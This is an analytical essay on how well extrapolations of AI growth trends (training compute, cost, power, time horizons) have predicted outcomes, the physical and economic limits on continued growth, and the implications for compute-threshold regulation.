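*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found experience curves only slightly more accurate than a trend over time. These curves relate a technology's cost to the total number of units ever produced. They therefore follow a cause of progress rather than time, which might help forecasters anticipate breaks. In the vast majority of cases, though, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

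### How past extrapolations fared

Moore's 1965 forecast relied on five data points. Our World in Data quotes him as expecting the yearly doubling to last "for at least 10 years", and it did. According to the middle row of the table, a ten-year forecast from a record that short is reliable only to within a factor of 16, so luck probably contributed to his forecast's accuracy.

In 1975, Moore revised his forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. The data up to then fitted a yearly doubling well, but he expected slower growth because he had split the trend into its causes and saw that one of them was nearly exhausted. Continuing the yearly doubling from 65,000 components in 1975 would give 3.7 × 10¹⁹ by 2024, about 180 million times the transistor count of Nvidia's Blackwell. Doubling every two years from the same start gives 1.5 trillion, only seven times Blackwell's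 count.

The trend that OpenAI published in 2018 failed much sooner. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's count. Doubling every 3.4 months from there would have led to a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2021 and one of about 2.6 × 10³¹ by July 2025. The largest run known at that time, for Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 50,000. Four years after the trend would have passed 10²⁷, the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking forecasters whether anyone would reach that level before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025).

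OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, calls it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term and considers several more years of growth possible, but warns that past trends can't show how long growth will last. Even this cautious view was too optimistic, because the size of the largest training run barely rose for the next three years. Some readers expected the slowdown, and *On AI and Compute*, an early commentary, calls the approaching end of the trend "an important point". In 2022, Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month doubling to show that its costs would become unsustainable. Sevilla and colleagues report that Lohn and Musser thought a slowdown might already have begun.

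Epoch AI's own check, in 2024, had much better results. It started from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and projected growth of 4× and 5× a year to the release dates of two later models.

| Model | Forecast at 4× a year | Forecast at 5× a year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

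Epoch had fitted the growth rate to data that included both models, so this was not a real forecast. The rates fitted only to data from before GPT-3, 3.2× and 6.9× a year, give estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The true figure lies between them, but after three and a half years they differ by a factor of 15.

Grok 4 is a fairer test because it appeared 14 months after Epoch's data ended. Extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute at 4× to 5× a year gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is in the lower part of that range. By November 2026, the low end of the forecast had risen to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the largest known run. Developers disclose too little to tell whether the forecast has now failed.

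Extrapolations can also be too low. The seven-month doubling that METR reported in March 2025 implied a time horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. Forecasts of real work have instead been too high. Naam compares the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 and 114 times the measured ones.

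### Why an S-curve fits the same data

Many things that start out growing exponentially later level off, and the record before the bend seldom reveals where the bend will come. The logistic curve, the most common S-curve, follows the equation

growth of *y* = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

where *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is far below *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of *k*. It falls to half of *k* at the inflection point, where *y* is half of *L*. In this table, three quantities start at 1 and initially grow 5× a year.

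| After | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 125 | 125 | 123 |
| 5 years | 3,125 | 3,115 | 2,381 |
| 8 years | 391,000 | 281,000 | 9,750 |
| 10 years | 9.8 million | 907,000 | 9,990 |

After five years, the lowest curve is only 24% below the exponential. That is well within the usual error of a training compute estimate, so nobody could reliably tell the curves apart. After ten years, they differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

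*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early observations determine the growth rate but contain little information about the ceiling. If growth stays exponential until *y* reaches half the ceiling and only then slows, even perfect measurements from before that point are compatible with any higher ceiling.

People who fit S-curves too early tend to predict that growth is about to slow. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. Since Hubbert's predictions of peak oil in 1956, many forecasters have announced an imminent peak in world production, but production kept rising. One study from July 2020 predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections in total, and within 14 months the count was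 at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, attributes this to a bias in the fit, which flattens as early and as low as the procedure permits. Larger errors in the data make the bias worse.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in February 2026 and found that the inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, though they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimized errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, the latest few models dominate the fit, and a tenfold error for a model with a horizon of seconds hardly counts.

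A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been under about five hours. The horizon measured in November 2026 was 27 hours, which rules out that ceiling even allowing for the change of tasks.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning. In the model, the reasoning curve passes its inflection point in June 2026 and total ability levels off soon after. The horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November, so this plateau hasn't appeared either. But the model's main idea can hold even if its dates are wrong. When improvements multiply one another, a new S-curve can keep total growth going while an older one flattens. On this view, extending a straight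 line on a logarithmic graph amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving on time, and the line provides no evidence that they will.

### What kept Moore's law steady

The breakthroughs that Moore's law required kept arriving because the entire industry worked to a schedule, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling. Chip makers treated the next doubling as a research target. From the early 1990s they also published joint roadmaps that set out, years ahead, what each generation of chips would require. Makers of lenses and chemicals could then plan for the same dates as the factories that would use their products.

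Keeping up with Moore's law took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, which is 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

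The size of the decline depends on which research is counted. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors reduces it to a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and AMD raises it to 352, but that poorly represents the industry's total research, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971 and grew enormously afterward. Bloom and colleagues also assume that transistor counts grew at a constant rate. If growth had slowed, productivity would have fallen even more.

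A steady trend can thus hide a steep rise in the effort behind it, and how long the trend lasts depends on how long that effort can keep rising. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. The cost of training frontier models has recently grown 3.5× a year, a rate that produces an 18-fold increase in about 28 months. AI developers have no shared roadmap comparable to the chip makers', but their construction plans offer some guidance. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a forecaster can check a two-year extrapolation of training compute against sites already under construction.

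## What sustained very high growth rates would imply

Growth of 5× a year multiplies a quantity by about 10 million in ten years, whereas doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. If training compute grew 5× a year for ten years from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run in 2035 would use about 5 × 10³³ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 10²² FLOP in nine months, so that run would need about 500 billion H100s. Even if chips became 32 times as fast by then, the run would still need 16 billion. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of only about 20 million H100s in total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

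Growth this fast has to slow down, and simple arithmetic gives the latest date when that can happen. On current trends, training runs will reach their longest useful length in about 2027, and a year or two later the leading AI companies will start to run short of computing capacity to take over from others.

### Years until a limit

A quantity that multiplies by *m* each year reaches a limit after

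years = ln(limit / present value) / ln *m*

If the limit itself grows by a factor *k* each year, *m*/*k* takes the place of *m*.

The time needed to reach a limit depends on the limit's logarithm, so the exact limit makes little difference. At 5× growth a year, a limit ten times as high delays the date by only 1.4 years, compared with 6.6 years for a quantity that doubles every two years. An argument that fast growth must end can therefore be sound even with only a rough estimate of the limit.

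Extrapolating a growth rate requires care, especially if the rate comes from a short period. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI points out that tripling every quarter would mean about 80-fold growth a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would exceed annual world economic output, about $120 trillion, in under two years.

### Money

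The table applies the formula to an imaginary training run that costs $1 billion today.

| Growth in cost per year | Years to $100 billion | Years to 1% of world output | Years to all of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 3.7 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| 2.4× | 5.3 | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| 2.0× | 6.6 | 10.2 | 16.9 |

Economic growth of 3% a year would add less than a year to any of these figures.

The 3.5× rate comes from Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. The 2.4× rate comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers 45 frontier models released up to the end of 2023. For each training run, the paper counts a share of the hardware's price, spread over the hardware's useful life, plus the cost of energy. The 95% interval is 2.0× to 3.1×. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raises the estimate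 to 2.9×.

Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026, the costliest known run on Poleg's data dashboard, which draws on Epoch's database, was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. That means costs grew about 2× a year, the rate in the last row of the table, though the database can't include runs whose details are secret.

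These costs also understate what a developer must spend up front. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, but that buying the hardware for it cost $800 million. A company that has to buy its hardware reaches any spending limit 2.4 years sooner if costs grow 3.5× a year, and 3.4 years sooner if they grow 2.4× a year.

Total spending on AI would become too large a share of the economy long before a single training run could cost as much as the world produces in a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The companies that build most of the data centers have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. If total AI spending grew at that rate, it would go from 1% to 10% of world output in 4.3 years.

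These companies can't pay for much more growth out of their current earnings. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that this spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Borrowing can postpone the limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it. Most of that debt pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of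 the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but asked for 8.5% on $4.5 billion that is unprotected and ranks last for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is convincing for the next year or two, since lenders were willing to provide more than five times Anthropic's yearly revenue. But a fivefold increase in what a company can spend supports only 1.3 years of growth at 3.5× a year. After that, its revenue has to grow as fast as its costs.

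### Power

The power needed to train a frontier model has grown 2.2× a year, and the largest runs passed 100 megawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Power grows more slowly than compute because leading AI chips do about 40% more arithmetic per watt each year and longer runs spread the same energy over more time. Epoch expects the largest run in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

If power use grows 2.2× a year, a 100-megawatt run reaches 5 GW in five years, the size of the largest single campus companies were reportedly considering in 2024. After 12 years, the run would need all 1,200 GW of US generating capacity.

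The limits also affect one another. If compute keeps growing 5× a year but runs stop getting longer, power must grow about 3.6× a year, and the run reaches 5 GW in three years instead of five. The power draw of disclosed runs has grown much more slowly. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* shows a twentyfold rise from GPT-3 in 2020 to August 2026, or 1.6× a year.

A single training run also accounts for only part of AI's power demand. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. If computing capacity grows 2.5× a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4× a year, power capacity must grow about 1.8× a year. At that rate, it would pass 100 GW in early 2028 and match total US generating capacity in 2032.

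Whether power will limit AI's growth is disputed. Large power stations can take five years to build, which could lead to a shortage. But Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing four well-known models, so a developer could pay double for electricity without much effect on the total. Epoch ranked power as the first constraint in 2024, but in December 2025 it argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Power seems more likely to delay particular sites than to cap overall growth this decade.

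### Training time

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models and found that training time had grown 1.4× a year since 2020. It estimates that the longest useful run is 8.6 months. If the trend continues, runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

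After that point, compute keeps growing, but by 3.6× a year instead of 5×, because training runs are no longer getting longer. A developer could make up the difference by adding chips even faster, but would then reach the limits on money and power sooner. Epoch AI expects the change to be gradual, with training time growing by 10–20% a year through 2030, because developers want results soon enough to use them in the next model.

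### The leading companies' share of world compute

A company can increase its computing capacity faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of that total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Together with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably still used less than half.

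These shares are rough because companies such as Google divide their chips among many uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind's compute anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow theirs 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches half in 3.2 years and 100% in 5.6 years. If the world total grows only 2.5× a year, the pace of chip sales since 2024, their share reaches half in two years and 100% in 3.4 years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected each of the largest two or three companies to have 15–20% by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was not far below that range.

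The companies can't reach 100% of total supply, since other firms also need chips. As their share rises, either their growth has to slow toward that of total supply, or total supply has to grow faster. For supply to grow 4× a year while chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Starting at $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach 10% of world output in two and a half years. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

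Compute would keep growing during a slowdown of this kind, because even with constant spending, companies would add chips every year, and the new ones would be better than the old. If the budget for the largest training run grew only 3% a year, in line with the economy, and performance per dollar continued to grow 49% a year, training compute would double about every 20 months, slightly faster than under Moore's law. Epoch AI earlier projected that the doubling time in such a period would be substantially longer than 20 months, which would be the case if chips improved more slowly.

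### The order of the limits

The dates in this table assume that each trend continues unchanged. The last row starts from a $1 billion run in 2027.

| Limit | Growth per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Longest useful training run (8.6 months) | 1.4× | 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic use half of world compute | 4×, against 2.5–3× for the world | 2028–2029 |
| One training run draws 5 GW | 2.2–3.6× | 2028–2030 |
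| AI spending reaches 10% of world output | 1.7× | about 2030 |
| One training run costs as much as world output | 2.4–3.5× | 2036–2040 |

The limit on training time takes effect first, but it only lowers the growth rate. The supply of compute is the first limit that could reduce the leading companies' growth to the worldwide rate, and it depends mostly on spending on chips and data centers. The 5 GW limit in the third row is less restrictive because developers can link several sites.

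Customer demand could slow training even sooner, because serving customers uses the same chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for AI-generated text appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Hourly GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year.

### How earlier predictions of an end turned out

People have made this kind of argument since OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time. In July 2018, Carey assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would reach $200 billion in five to six years. Carey took that as the most a government might spend. It was 1% of US economic output, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. A private company with $20 billion to spend could no longer afford the largest experiment after 3.5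 to 4.5 years. Much cheaper hardware could extend the trend to ten years at most.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years. Carey called this a bold prediction, and it proved wrong. The size of the largest training run stalled almost immediately, well before costs reached Carey's limits. GPT-4, released nearly five years later, cost about $40 million to train, 1/500 of Carey's private limit. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds and warned that growth might end sooner.

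Carey also compared the trend with the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using a middle estimate of the brain's computing speed. At the 2018 growth rate, a training run would have reached that amount by early 2022. Grok 4 came close in July 2025. The milestone is a poor guide to ability, because the estimates of the brain's speed that Carey used differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.

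Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a more detailed calculation in January 2022. They priced compute at the rental rates for Google's chips, about $450 for a petaflop/s-day. The trend implied that a run would use about a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would cost over $450 million. If the trend continued, one run would cost a larger share of the economy by October 2024 than the Apollo program did in its peak year, and more than total US output by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still exceed total US output by May 2027.

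The same analysis found a similar limit for chips. If growth continued, training one model by December 2025 would take every AI chip in every data center for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as estimated, that limit would be reached a year later.

Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the 3.4-month doubling would end within two to three years. That didn't establish how fast compute would grow afterward, and their expectations about what would follow were less accurate. They thought progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and that the difficulty of coordinating many chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. One of the largest systems they described used 4,480 GPUs. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 later that year, and frontier training compute kept growing about 4× a year.

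Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether a slower growth rate of 4× a year could last until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
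| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint arises because some training steps must happen in sequence, and each takes a minimum time however many chips a developer has. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible, but left open whether anyone would pay for it.

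To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would rise about 200-fold instead of 5,000-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

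The forecast has held up so far. Getting from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 3× a year. If no larger run had taken place by November 2026, the required rate from then on would be 4.3× a year. Chip supply is also on course. Epoch's central estimate assumed 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, and at 2.5× a year the world total would pass that number in late 2027. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch still describes the trends as likely to continue through 2030, whereas in its May analysis of compute shares it expects a change within a few years. Both can be right, because reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 doesn't require growth of 5× a year.

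### What a 13-year time horizon would mean

The formula also works for time horizons. A 27-hour horizon that grew 10× a year would reach 27,000 hours in three years, which is about 13 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. Six months later it would exceed the hours in a 40-year career.

The projected horizon depends heavily on its growth rate. If it doubled every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 950 hours, or half a working year, in three years.

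Taken literally, a 13-year horizon would mean that a model had a 50% chance of completing a well-defined software project that would take one skilled person 13 years. It would not mean that the model worked for 13 years, or that it was 1,000 times as capable as a model with a 27-hour horizon. A company also could not necessarily give the model a job for 13 years, because jobs involve changing goals and other people, and METR's tasks include little of either.

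Nobody could measure such a horizon by timing people, as METR usually does, because one task would take someone 13 years. Companies also give projects of that size to teams, so the time would depend on how well the work divides among people. Long before 2029, METR would have to rely on experts' guesses about task length or on a different measure. The extrapolation is most useful as a sign that the current method will soon be unable to measure the longest tasks AI can do.

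### Whether AI research could keep the rate high

The limits on money, power and chips constrain the growth of compute. AI could still improve quickly with the same amount of compute if algorithms kept getting better, and AI may eventually discover those better algorithms itself.

Forethought, a research organization, calls the extreme case a software intelligence explosion. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms produce better AI researchers, which find still better algorithms, without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could then go from human level to far beyond it in a few months or years.

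A simple model shows what this depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *c* is a constant, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows over time. If AI does the research, *R* can grow in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(1−*β*), which rises as the software improves if *β* is below 1 and falls if *β* is above 1.

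According to figures from Bloom and colleagues, research effort on chips rose 18-fold while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, which gives a *β* of about 0.2. If AI software had a similar *β*, growth would accelerate strongly. But this estimate comes from a different technology, and the model assumes that research requires only thinking.

AI researchers also need compute to run experiments. Suppose *R* depends on researchers with a weight of *s* and on experimental compute with a weight of 1 − *s*. If the compute stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*s*−*β*), so growth accelerates only if *β* is below *s*. The more experiments matter, the smaller *s* is and the weaker the feedback. In the worst case, researchers can't substitute for experiments at all, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same training runs. Forethought considers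 this the best objection to its own argument.

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is still thin. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research was "Not yet". A few weeks later, METR's assessment found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is consistent with an early feedback effect. But Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing about 4× a year, so AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of more hardware. The website Globaia notes that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and may have missed some.

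The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can believe that training compute will grow more slowly after 2030 and also that AI will improve faster. The positions conflict over whether AI could raise economic output fast enough to pay for continued growth in compute. Carey saw this as the only way for the 2018 trend to last much beyond a decade, and calculated that output would have to grow at least tenfold a year. At the current growth rate of training costs, output would have to grow 3.5× a year, an increase of 250%, once spending had reached its largest possible share of the economy. World output now grows about 3% a year.

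The case for a slowdown in compute is therefore stronger, because it rests on measurable quantities and requires no assumptions about future discoveries. But it doesn't show that AI progress will slow by the same amount.

### Rules with fixed compute thresholds

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

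If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5× a year, it goes from matching a legal threshold to exceeding it tenfold in about 17 months. At 4× a year this takes 20 months, and at 6× it takes 15. If training compute doubled every two years, it would take 6.6 years, so a threshold could stay close to the frontier through several rounds of legislation. The EU's law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 had already passed that level a year before the EU adopted the law, and Grok 4 exceeded it 50-fold.

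A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, so a rule written for a handful of the largest models comes to apply to many ordinary ones. If smaller developers' compute grows as fast as the frontier's, a developer that uses 1% as much compute as the leader crosses the threshold 2.9 years later. Epoch AI has projected how many models will exceed various thresholds, using trends in investment and in how closely developers follow the frontier.

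Regulators could raise the threshold regularly or define it relative to the largest run. Whether they should depends on the rule's purpose. A relative threshold suits a rule about the most advanced models, whose risks are the least known. It suits a rule about a particular danger less well, because the danger remains when larger models come out. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would even have to fall over time as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.8-fold a year, then after two years a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do what once took nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
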